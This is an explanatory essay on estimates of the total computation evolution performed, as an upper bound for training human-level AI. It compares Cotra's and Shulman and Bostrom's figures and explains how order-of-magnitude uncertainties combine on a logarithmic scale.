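# How uncertainty combines in estimates of the total computation done by evolution

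## The estimate as a product of three numbers

Animal nervous systems have been processing information for roughly 600 million years, and several authors have tried to express the total as a number of computer operations. They want the number as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to train human-level AI. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so a large enough computer could in principle do the same by simulating evolution until something as capable as a human appeared, though engineers will probably find a method that needs less computation. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already argued from evolution that such AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, then estimated that rerunning evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second for a year.

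The best-known single figure is 10^41 operations, from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared several biological quantities with the computation needed to train such a system, and the evolutionary total was the largest of them. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, treats the ability to match the computation of all animals in history as an extreme milestone. He argues that it would be a significant surprise if transformative AI still didn't exist by the time anyone could afford that much computation.

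### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate. Notation in the literature is inconsistent. Shulman and Bostrom write "FLOPS" for the rate, while other authors write "FLOPs" for the plural of the amount.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. For scale, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's 10^41 is about fourteen orders of magnitude larger.

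Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so a figure in FLOP/s for an animal is the number of arithmetic steps per second that a computer would need to do what the animal's nervous system does. That number depends on how much of the biology the computer has to reproduce, which Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report, lists among the open questions about the whole estimate.

### The formula and Cotra's values

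Cotra starts from two factors, the time since the first neurons and the computation going on at any one moment. She then splits the second into a population and a rate per animal, which gives

total FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at a time × FLOP/s per animal.

The units cancel, leaving FLOP. The population is the number of animals alive at one moment, not the number ever born, so the calculation does not include lifespans or birth rates. A worm that lives two weeks and a successor that lives the next two weeks count as one animal present for a month.

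To estimate the time, Cotra reasons that virtually all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split from other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei). Timetree.org, which collects estimates of when lineages diverged, dates that split to around 600 million years ago. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the span is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

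The population is 10^21 nematodes, a phylum of mostly microscopic worms. Cotra used the middle of a range of 10^20 to 10^22 from a Reducing Suffering web page, *How many wild animals are there?* The page multiplies densities of 10^5 to 10^8 worms per square metre by about 10^14 square metres of biologically productive land, which gives 10^19 to 10^22 in soils, and assumes that the sea holds a comparable number. It labels its table "amateur estimates", but the middle of the nematode range also has support from published research. The page reproduces a 2018 table by the biologists Bar-On, Phillips and Milo that lists 10^21 nematodes, and quotes a 2019 survey by van den Hoogen and colleagues that found 4.4 × 10^20 in surface soils alone.

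All of these counts are of worms alive today. Nobody has counts for the Cambrian, and Cotra simply assumes that the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has stayed about the same.

The rate, 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, has the least support. Cotra assumes it and notes in a footnote that *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the nematode that laboratories study most, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. This is slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. Her figure for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s over 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, gives between one and ten operations per synapse per second, so her estimates for worms and people are at least roughly consistent.

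Multiplying the three values gives

10^16 s × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra uses a nematode to represent the whole animal kingdom because of how the totals compare. At any moment, 10^21 nematodes at 10^4 FLOP/s each perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24, which is nearly as much. But the human population was tiny for almost all of the period. Shulman and Bostrom put it below 10^7 before agriculture, and at Cotra's rate per brain that many people would perform at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. She concludes that the typical animal over the whole history was tiny, and calls it the "average ancestor". The name is a little misleading, because the sum includes every worm alive, and nearly all of them belong to lines that did not lead to humans.

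A 2026 retrospective on her report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, goes further and endorses the idea that all animals other than nematodes are a rounding error. Cotra's own argument is weaker, because she notes that her count leaves out other animals with equally small nervous systems, and she uses only humans in her comparison with large brains. Strictly, the total computation at any moment is each kind of animal's population times its rate of computation, added up over every kind. One population times one rate can replace that sum only if the stand-in animal accounts for most of it, or if the rate is an average over all the animals counted.

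### Adding exponents

The logarithm to base ten of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give it, so the logarithm of 10^21 is 21. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

log(10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4) = 16 + 21 + 4 = 41.

Without rounding, the time span has a logarithm of 16.28. If each of the worm's 7,500 synapses counts as exactly one operation per second, the rate has a logarithm of 3.88. The sum 16.28 + 21 + 3.88 is about 41.15 when calculated from unrounded terms, or 1.4 × 10^41 FLOP. Cotra rounded the time down and the rate up, so the two roundings partly cancel.

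In this form, the effect of an error depends only on the factor by which an input is wrong, not on the size of the input. If the true population is ten times larger than Cotra's figure, the 21 becomes a 22 and the total rises to 42. If the true rate per worm is ten times larger, the 4 becomes a 5 and the total also rises to 42. An error of a factor of two changes the total by only 0.3. Replacing 600 million years with a billion, as Cotra does in passing, adds about 0.2.

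On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range from 10^20 to 10^22 is 10^21, which is a factor of ten from either end, whereas the ordinary average is about 5 × 10^21. Cotra's population figure is the logarithmic middle, which is the natural choice for a quantity known only to within a factor.

### Point estimates, ranges and distributions

The figures so far come in different forms, which commit the people who give them to different claims. A point estimate, such as "10^21 nematodes", is a single best guess, and on its own it doesn't show how wrong it might be. Sometimes a rounding convention gives the reader some idea. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo state that they rounded their counts to the nearest order of magnitude to reflect their uncertainty, so readers know that their 10^21 is a rough figure.

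Whoever gave the nematode range of 10^20 to 10^22 evidently thinks that the true number lies between those limits, but attaches no probability to that. A reader cannot tell whether the chance of a value outside the limits is one in three or one in a hundred, or whether values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends. Two ranges of equal width can therefore express very different degrees of confidence. A range can also reflect a choice rather than ignorance of a fact. Much of the width of Shulman and Bostrom's range, for example, comes from how finely one chooses to simulate a neuron.

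A probability distribution gives information that a range leaves out, because it assigns a probability to every interval of possible values, with a total probability of one. Suppose a biologist gives a 50% chance that the number of nematodes lies between 10^20.5 and 10^21.5, a 25% chance that it is lower and a 25% chance that it is higher. These three probabilities form a coarse distribution, which includes a 50% interval. A finer distribution would also give a median, the value that the true number is equally likely to be above or below. A point estimate is not enough to recover the distribution, because countless distributions have a median of 10^21, some of them very narrow and some spanning ten orders of magnitude.

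The 10^41 figure is a point estimate because it is the product of three point estimates. Cotra later built a distribution with its median near 10^41, but the distribution describes a different quantity.

### Computation performed and computation needed

The product of the three factors estimates the computation that evolution performed, whereas Cotra's distribution is for the computation needed to train a transformative model. Evolution's computation is in the past and has one true value once someone has fixed what counts as an operation in a nervous system. The computation needed for training depends on what engineers know how to do. Cotra defines it relative to the algorithms and model designs of 2020, and any better method discovered since then lowers it.

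A fourth factor links them:

computation needed = k × computation performed,

where k measures how wasteful or efficient human engineering is compared with natural selection. What Cotra calls the evolution anchor hypothesis is the assumption that k is somewhere around one, because our training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. She does not think this likely. She gives the hypothesis a probability of about 10%, gives about 80% to hypotheses on which training costs less, and leaves about 10% for the possibility that training costs more than any of her biological comparisons would predict.

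There are good reasons to expect k to be far below one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems that had to keep up with evolving parasites, and that evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. They think an engineer could avoid such waste fairly easily, and that this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, with no good basis for choosing among these. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would lower Cotra's figure to 10^36 FLOP, and a reduction of 10 would lower it to 10^31. Cotra adds that population sizes reflect how many animals a habitat can feed, not how many an efficient search would require. She also notes that AlphaStar, a system DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At 10^25 FLOP per second, the world's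 nematodes perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second, which is far less time than evolution took to produce an animal that could play the game.

But k could also exceed one, so the ceiling is only rough. The formula counts only nervous systems. Animals evolved in a physical world that already existed, whereas a simulated evolution would also have to compute their bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom note that a faithful physical simulation could take far more computation than the brains, but they doubt that anyone would need such fidelity.

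Luck is harder to account for, because any species able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however rare success is elsewhere. If only one planet in a thousand with a history like Earth's produced human-level intelligence, faithfully rerunning evolution would take a thousand attempts on average to succeed. The expected total would then be 10^44 FLOP, even though the computation performed on Earth was 10^41.

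Popular accounts tend to leave out k. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that, under one anchor, AI would take 10^45 FLOP because that is how many calculations all animal brains have made. This figure is four orders of magnitude above Cotra's. The word "because" also presents the most doubtful step in the argument as part of the arithmetic.

Suppose a new soil survey found ten times as many nematodes as anyone had thought, and that the same held throughout the past. The estimate of the computation performed would rise to 10^42 FLOP. Someone who treated the computation performed and the computation needed as the same quantity would have to conclude that training AI takes ten times more computation than they had thought, even though the survey provided no evidence about engineering. If the extra worms did nothing to speed the evolution of human intelligence, it makes sense to lower k by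 a factor of ten and leave the computation needed unchanged.

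## Where the range of 10^31 to 10^44 comes from

Cotra settled on one number for the arithmetic that a worm's nervous system does. Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation eight years earlier without choosing a single value for that step, and their answer spans thirteen orders of magnitude. They count neurons instead of animals, and they ask how fast a computer would have to be to replay evolution in one year:

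required FLOP/s = neurons alive at a time × FLOP/s per neuron × speed-up.

The speed-up is needed because a computer that simulated the world's neurons in real time would take a billion years to replay a billion years of evolution. To finish in one year, it would have to run 10^9 times faster.

### Counting the neurons

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that varies candidate solutions, tests each one and keeps the better ones. The testing usually takes most of the computation. Shulman and Bostrom think that testing an artificial animal for intelligence probably requires simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks, so the number of neurons is a better measure of the work than the number of animals.

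They leave out everything before nervous systems because the important ideas for AI may lie in the structure of nervous systems. This choice matters a lot because the world holds 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus) and only about 10^19 insects. They note that Eric Baum partly disagrees, since he thinks the older organisation of the genome already helped the search.

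Insects stand in for land animals in their count, where Cotra used nematodes. A honeybee has just under 10^6 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 10^5, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately err on the high side and give every insect the brain of a fruit fly:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons.

They then multiply by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (small crustaceans that live in water), which gives 10^25 neurons. The few people alive before agriculture, with under 10^11 neurons each, had less than a ten-millionth of the total.

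The billion years is generous too, as it is longer than nervous systems have existed, but this hardly affects the answer.

The calculation uses a single value for the number of neurons, 10^25, and a single value for the time, 10^9. The required speed is therefore 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 times the speed needed to simulate one neuron. Any spread that follows from the stated inputs must come from the estimate for one neuron.

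### The cost of simulating one neuron

The figures for the computation needed to simulate a neuron go back to Izhikevich's 2004 paper *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, which counted the operations that each of eleven mathematical models of a neuron needs to simulate one millisecond of activity. Shulman and Bostrom cite these figures from a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg.

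The integrate-and-fire model requires the least computation. It represents the neuron as a single voltage that changes with the input and resets when it reaches a threshold. Updating it takes four arithmetic operations and one comparison per millisecond, or about 5,000 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom put "extremely simple" models at about 1,000 FLOP/s, which is the same figure rounded down by a factor of five.

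The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the sodium and potassium currents that produce the voltage. It has to follow the shape of each electrical spike, so Izhikevich updates it every tenth of a millisecond, and each update takes 120 operations. That is 1,200 operations per millisecond, or 1.2 million per second.

A multicompartment model divides the neuron's branches into short segments, each with its own voltage. Simulating each segment takes roughly as much computation as simulating a whole single-voltage neuron, so the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap adds three to four orders of magnitude. A model can instead represent a whole group of neurons as one unit. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this could reduce the computation by two to three orders of magnitude compared with the simple models.

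Multiplying each computing requirement by 10^34 gives the speed needed for a one-year run, and multiplying that speed by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total computation.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
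| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartment | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The differences between these levels are less certain than they look. Izhikevich's own model, which reproduces most of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 operations per millisecond by his count, about a hundredth of the Hodgkin-Huxley figure. But he used the simplest numerical method and chose time steps that gave reasonable results. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, determined the time steps needed for accurate solutions and found that the two models require similar amounts of computation. So the difference of roughly two orders of magnitude between those models depends on how much numerical error one will accept.

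A larger problem is that Izhikevich's counts include only the current in the cell body, not the synapses. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap describes a simulation of 22 million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, each with six compartments and about 500 synapses, on an IBM supercomputer. One second of neural activity took 5,942 seconds to compute on hardware with a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That works out to around 3 × 10^9 operations per neuron for each simulated second, whereas six compartments would need about 7 million by Izhikevich's count. Some of the difference is overhead, because computers rarely reach their nominal speed, but most of the computation was for the synapses. A neuron whose equations put it on the Hodgkin-Huxley row can therefore require as much computation as one on the multicompartment row.

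The lowest row has the same weakness. The roadmap includes a level that models a human brain as 10^8 populations of about a thousand neurons each. It estimates that this level requires 10^15 FLOP/s, assuming 10^13 connections between the populations, each updated 100 times a second. Divided among 10^11 neurons, that is 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, far more than the 1 to 10 in the table. The figure for insects should be lower because human neurons, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, have unusually many synapses. But if the connections remain, merging neurons into groups reduces the computation by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of units.

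### Checking the arithmetic

Multiplying 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a multicompartment neuron by 10^34 gives 1.2 × 10^44, which reproduces the upper end of the published range.

The stated inputs do not reproduce the published lower end of 10^31. The lowest figure for a neuron in the table is 1 FLOP/s, which gives 10^34, a thousand times more. The inputs therefore produce a range of ten orders of magnitude instead of the published thirteen.

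Shulman and Bostrom do not show how they arrived at 10^31. Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence has the same inputs and the same range, also without the intermediate steps. The slides for Shulman's talk on the same argument, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contain no computation figures. The following is a reconstruction that neither author has endorsed in these works.

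One possibility is that the low end uses a smaller number of neurons. If insects have a thousand neurons each, in line with the remark that most small ones may have "only a few thousand", the total is

10^19 insects × 10^3 neurons × 10^9 × 1 FLOP/s = 10^31 FLOP/s.

This matches, but it uses the lowest value of "a few thousand" and leaves out the extra factor of ten for other animals. It also conflicts with the sentence introducing the range, in which the simulation covers 10^25 neurons.

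Another possible explanation for the low end is that someone confused milliseconds with seconds. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap contains this mistake in the last entry of its list of estimates for the human brain, which multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 compartments and by 1,200 FLOPS to get 1.2 × 10^18. But 1,200 is the number of operations per millisecond, so the result should have been 1.2 × 10^21. If someone made the same mistake with the simple models, they would have entered them at about 1 FLOP/s instead of 1,000. Taking off three more orders of magnitude for abstraction would leave 10^-3 FLOP/s per neuron, and 10^34 × 10^-3 is 10^31. However, Shulman and Bostrom convert the figures for both the simple and the Hodgkin-Huxley models correctly in their text, so the mistake would have to affect only the low end.

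The first reading seems somewhat more likely, since it needs only a number that appears in the paper, but the evidence is thin. If the first reading is right, three of the thirteen orders of magnitude in the range come from uncertainty about how many neurons there are, and the other ten come from the choice of neuron model. If the second is right, three of the thirteen are a mistake and the range should start at 10^34.

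The missing factor also affects Shulman and Bostrom's claim that even a century of continued Moore's law would not be enough to reach their range. They compare that range with the K computer, then the world's fastest, at 10^16 FLOP/s. At their rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century of growth would raise that speed to about 10^31 FLOP/s, almost exactly the low end of the published range. If the low end is 10^34, reaching it at the same rate would take about 120 years.

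### The unit of the range

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are the speeds a computer would need to finish the run in one year. If it had ten years, it could be ten times slower, and the range would be 10^30 to 10^43 FLOP/s for the same total computation. That total is about 3 × 10^38 FLOP at the low end of the range and 3 × 10^51 FLOP at the high end.

Cotra's 10^41 is already a total. To compare it with Shulman and Bostrom's range one has to divide by the seconds in a year:

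10^41 FLOP ÷ (3.2 × 10^7 s) ≈ 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s.

After this conversion, the figure of 10^41 lies near the bottom of the published range of 10^31 to 10^44, and just below the bottom of the range that the stated inputs produce. If a reader overlooked the unit, the figure would seem to fall in the upper part of the published range, a little above the Hodgkin-Huxley value.

The estimates nearly match at the low end because Cotra assumes that all animals together perform 10^25 FLOP/s at any moment, and Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would perform the same amount at 1 FLOP/s each. The remaining factor of three comes from time, because a billion years is 3 × 10^16 seconds and Cotra used 10^16. The agreement is partly luck, since Cotra's calculation is based on worms and Shulman and Bostrom's on insect neurons, but it shows that Cotra's estimate corresponds to the least computationally demanding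 kind of neuron model that Shulman and Bostrom consider.

Later uses of the range have mostly kept the unit. Bostrom's book states the one-year run and compares the result with the speed of a supercomputer, as the 2012 paper does. Shulman and Bostrom are less careful a page later in the paper, where they say the same 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS pertains to "the number of neural computations" in our evolutionary past. Anyone who read only that sentence would take the range for a total and underestimate the actual total by a factor of 30 million.

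In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave Bostrom's estimate as 10^30 to 10^40 "FLOPSyears". The unit is correct, because a FLOPS-year is the amount of computation done in a year at one operation per second, but the upper figure is 10,000 times too low. Christiano reckoned that 500 billion dollars would buy about 10^20 FLOPS-years, and concluded that the gap was between 10 and 20 orders of magnitude. With the published range of 10^31 to 10^44, it would have been between 11 and 24.

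These totals, like Cotra's, leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Sempere (2022) considers such a simulation necessary in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

### Likely and unlikely values inside the range

Like the nematode range, this range has no probabilities attached. A reader will expect an answer near 10^34 if they think evolution would work just as well with groups of neurons as units, or 10^43 or more if they are convinced that the branches of each neuron do essential computing.

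The middle of the range, about 3 × 10^37 on a logarithmic scale, is no help either, because it depends on which levels of detail Shulman and Bostrom included. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap has further levels that track proteins and finally single molecules. It estimates that simulating a human brain molecule by molecule would take 10^43 FLOP/s, or 10^32 FLOP/s per neuron. With that figure, Shulman and Bostrom's calculation would give 10^66 FLOP/s, and the middle of the range would move up by eleven orders of magnitude. Few people believe that intelligence requires such detail, which is presumably why Shulman and Bostrom left it out. If so, the range already includes a judgment about probability, but one that was never given a number.

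In Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, Joseph Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Dividing by 10^11 neurons gives 10^4 and 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. The first figure lies between those for the simple models and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and the second is close to the figure for the multicompartment model that needs the most computation.

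If insect neurons need as much computation as human ones, Carlsmith's judgments carry over directly to Shulman and Bostrom's calculation. The required speed would then more likely than not be 10^38 FLOP/s or less, and the chance that it exceeds 10^44 would be under 10%, so a value near the top of the range would be fairly unlikely. The transfer is rough because insect neurons have fewer synapses and so probably need less computation, and because Carlsmith asks what it takes to match a brain's performance, which may require less computation than simulating the brain. He also stresses that the science is far from settled.

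## How uncertainties of several orders of magnitude combine

Carlsmith's probabilities apply to a single input, the computation per neuron. An estimate of evolution's total computation multiplies that input by others that are also uncertain, so finding a probability for the total requires combining several distributions. The standard rules for combining measurement errors also work for errors of several orders of magnitude if one applies them to the logarithms of the inputs.

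### Why variances add

The usual reference for the rules for combining uncertainties is the guide to measurement uncertainty by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008). JCGM (2023) still lists it as the part to use for these rules. Its basic measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean.

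The logarithm of the total is the sum of the logarithms of the three inputs. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which those three logarithms differ from their means. The logarithm of the total then differs from its own mean by a + b + c, and

(a + b + c)² = a² + b² + c² + 2ab + 2ac + 2bc.

The variance of the total is the average of the left-hand side. If the inputs are independent, the average of ab equals the average of a times the average of b. Both of these are zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out on average. The same holds for ac and bc, which leaves

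σ_total² = σ_1² + σ_2² + σ_3²,

where each σ is the standard deviation of a base-ten logarithm, in orders of magnitude. To get the standard deviation of the total, one squares the three standard deviations, adds the squares and takes the square root. This is called adding in quadrature.

Two inputs are independent here if learning the true value of one would not change anyone's estimate of the other. The definition refers to estimates because the inputs themselves are not random. The number of nematodes alive today, for example, is fixed, even though we don't know it exactly. JCGM likewise treats a measured quantity as fixed and uses a random variable to represent knowledge of it.

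Laboratories often skip the logarithms. For a product, JCGM squares and adds the relative uncertainties, and in one of its examples, errors of 0.25%, 0.57% and 0.82% combine to 1.03%. This shortcut uses a straight-line approximation to the product, which is fine for errors of around one percent but fails badly for errors of a factor of ten. For example, if the logarithms of three inputs follow bell curves, and each input has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of ten of its median, then the standard deviation of each input is about 2.5 times its mean. The shortcut would give the product a standard deviation of 4.3 times its mean, but the correct figure is about 19 times. JCGM notes that taking logarithms makes the relation exactly linear, so adding the uncertainties of the logarithms in quadrature avoids this error, however wide the uncertainties are.

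### Three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten

Suppose three independent inputs each have a 90% interval of ±1 order of magnitude, from a tenth of the best estimate to ten times it. What is the 90% interval of their product?

One way to combine the ranges is to multiply the three low ends together, then the three high ends. The products are a thousandth of the central estimate and a thousand times it, so the combined range is ±3 orders of magnitude. Ranges like Shulman and Bostrom's, which run from the least to the most demanding assumptions, are of this kind.

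Quadrature gives a much narrower interval. In a normal distribution, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, so each input has a standard deviation of 1/1.645, or about 0.61 orders. The product has a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.61²), or about 1.05 orders, and 1.645 times that is 1.73. Since the factor 1.645 is the same at every step, one can also combine the half-widths directly:

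√(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

The product therefore has a 90% interval of about ±1.7 orders, or a factor of 54 either way instead of 1,000.

The two answers differ because the first assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. Each input has a 5% chance of falling below its interval, so the chance that all three do is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Usually a low value of one input is combined with a middling or high value of another, and the errors partly cancel.

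The product can still fall more than three orders of magnitude below the central estimate without all three inputs being that low, for example if two of them are extremely low. The chance of a product more than three orders too low is about 1 in 450, and the chance of one more than three orders too high is the same. So the ±3 range is a 99.6% interval. Someone who reads it as a 90% interval, like those of the inputs, will think the total is much less certain than it is.

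Squaring the half-widths also gives most of the weight to the widest input. If the half-widths of the three 90% intervals are 3, 1 and 1 orders of magnitude, the product's half-width is √11, or about 3.3. Halving both small half-widths only reduces this to 3.1, but halving the large one reduces it to 2.1.

### The log-normal distribution

The factor of 1.645 assumed that the logarithm of each input follows a normal distribution. A quantity with this property has a log-normal distribution. With natural logarithms, its probability density is

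f(x) = 1 / (xσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)), for x > 0,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. To convert σ to orders of magnitude, one divides it by ln 10, which is about 2.3. The median is e^μ. In orders of magnitude, the 90% interval runs from the median divided by 10^(1.645σ) to the median multiplied by the same factor.

A lognormal distribution is symmetrical with thin tails on a logarithmic scale, but it has a long tail of high values on an ordinary scale. *Lognormals and friends* (2020), a set of lecture slides from the University of Vermont, lists it among the heavy-tailed distributions.

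Limpert and Stahel (2001), in *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences*, explain that many independent influences tend to produce a normal distribution when they add up and a log-normal one when they multiply. In their example, fruit sizes vary by a factor of two in either direction, so a large fruit exceeds the typical size by more than a small fruit falls short of it.

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal under fairly broad conditions. *Lognormal Distribution*, a set of notes from the University of Texas, derives a version for products by taking logarithms and applying the theorem to the resulting sum. One of its examples is the concentration of a pollutant after successive dilutions.

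An estimate of evolution's computation has only three factors, but the sum of their logarithms can still be normal or close to it. If all three logarithms are normal, their sum is exactly normal, and the central limit theorem isn't needed. Three flat distributions of equal width also have a nearly normal sum. JCGM calculates that the 95% interval of this sum is ±1.937 standard deviations, compared with ±1.960 for a normal distribution. The match is worse for the 99% interval, which is ±2.379 compared with ±2.576.

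The theorem gives much less support if one factor is far more uncertain than the others, as is likely here. JCGM's condition is that the variance of the sum is much larger than the variance of any single non-normal input. When one input supplies most of the variance, the sum's distribution has roughly the same shape as that input's.

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to JCGM's guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also publishes, illustrates the size of the error from assuming a normal distribution. Its test adds four quantities with flat distributions. When all four have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is ±3.88, and the normal assumption gives ±3.92. When one of them has a standard deviation of 10, the correct interval is ±17.0, but the normal assumption gives ±19.9. If the quantities were logarithms and the dominant one had a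 standard deviation of one order of magnitude, these intervals would be ±1.70 and ±1.99 orders, so the normal assumption would place each end too far out by a factor of about two. That error is small next to an uncertainty of several orders, but it would be larger in the far tails, where the flat distribution has no probability.

In the Drake equation, a single factor accounts for even more of the uncertainty. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) estimates that scientific uncertainty covers 0.9 orders of magnitude for the rate of star formation, 8.3 for the lifetime of a civilisation and 200 for the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears. Combining all seven widths in quadrature gives about 200.2 orders, so the other six factors together add only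 0.2. Having seven factors is therefore not enough to justify a log-normal distribution for the result, which would require a reason to think that the logarithm of that one fraction is normally distributed.

### What the shape does to the tails

The shape of the distribution chosen for the dominant input largely determines the shape of the answer. Three distributions are obvious candidates for a quantity known only to within a factor. In a log-normal, values near the middle are most likely, and the probability falls off smoothly without reaching zero. A log-uniform gives every order of magnitude between two limits the same probability and excludes values outside them. In a skewed log-normal, the logarithm of the quantity follows a lopsided bell curve, which can represent the view that the true value might be far above the best guess but probably not far below it.

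The table compares the distributions. The log-normal and the log-uniform both have a 90% interval of ±1 order of magnitude around the median, so the limits of the log-uniform are at ±1.11 orders. The skewed version is the same log-normal with every deviation above the median doubled, so its 90% interval runs from −1 to +2 orders.

| Shape of each input | Chance of exceeding 10 times the median | Chance of exceeding 100 times the median | 90% interval of a product of three, in orders |
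|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 5% | 0.05% | −1.7 to +1.7 |
| Log-uniform | 5% | 0 | −1.8 to +1.8 |
| Skewed log-normal | 21% | 5% | −1.7 to +3.6 |

Replacing the log-normal with the log-uniform hardly changes the interval of the product, but it matters a lot for extreme values. The log-normal gives a value above 100 times the median a 1 in 2,000 chance, while the log-uniform rules it out. Hard limits are usually too confident for estimating extremes, since few people who give a range would be certain that the truth cannot lie just beyond it.

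Skewed inputs also shift the median of the product. If the logarithms of the inputs are distributed symmetrically, the median of the product equals the product of the medians, so multiplying best guesses gives the right central estimate. With the skewed inputs in the table, the median of the product is about four times the product of the three medians, because the large upward deviations outweigh the smaller downward ones. A skewed interval centred on the product of the three best guesses would therefore be centred too low.

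A distribution can also be skewed on a logarithmic scale without anyone intending it. Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example in which the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives 0.1^9, or one in a billion, and at that rate a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have a 3.7 × 10^-44 probability of containing no intelligent life. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45% of the time.

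Each factor in this example is at most twice its midpoint, but it has a 10% chance of being under 0.02 and a 1% chance of being under 0.002. On a logarithmic scale, each factor therefore has a long tail of low values, and so does the product, whose median is about one in 11 billion.

OIML's rule for choosing a probability distribution is to use the one that assumes least beyond the available information. This is a flat distribution when only a lower and an upper limit are known, and a normal distribution when a best estimate and a standard deviation are known. OIML states these results for the quantity itself, but the rule gives different answers if it is applied to the logarithm, so the estimator has to choose a scale first. For a number between 1 and 100, a flat distribution gives a 91% chance that the number is above 10. A distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale gives a 50% chance,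 which is closer to what most people mean when they give a range of two orders of magnitude.

### The argument over log-uniform guesses

Paul Christiano and the commenter Veedrac argued about the log-uniform distribution in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky's defence of Cotra's report against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They were discussing the computation needed to build human-level AI, not the computation evolution performed.

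Christiano held that if 10^43 operations would be enough for some task and 10^23 would not, there is a *prima facie* case for a 50% chance that 10^33 would be enough. Spreading the probability evenly over those 20 orders of magnitude gives each one 5%, so there is a 20% chance that the amount needed lies within the first four orders above 10^23. If the upper limit were 40 orders above 10^23, each order would get only 2.5%. The upper limit therefore matters even to people who expect AI to arrive long before anyone reaches it.

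Veedrac found this wild, because the upper limit comes from one method, a brute-force simulation of evolution. Veedrac saw no reason why the computation needed by a different method, such as a large neural network, should depend on that limit. It is easy to find problems where the computation needed by a naive method is a poor guide to how much the best method needs. Veedrac also thought that evolutionary search with four more orders of magnitude of computation would still be far too weak, so 20% was much too high for any method derived from it.

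Christiano answered that the existence of a slow algorithm is often good evidence that a problem is solvable, and that improvements from 10^40 operations to 10^30 seem routine. He defended the 20% only as a starting point for someone who had just this one consideration, and added that nobody would stop there.

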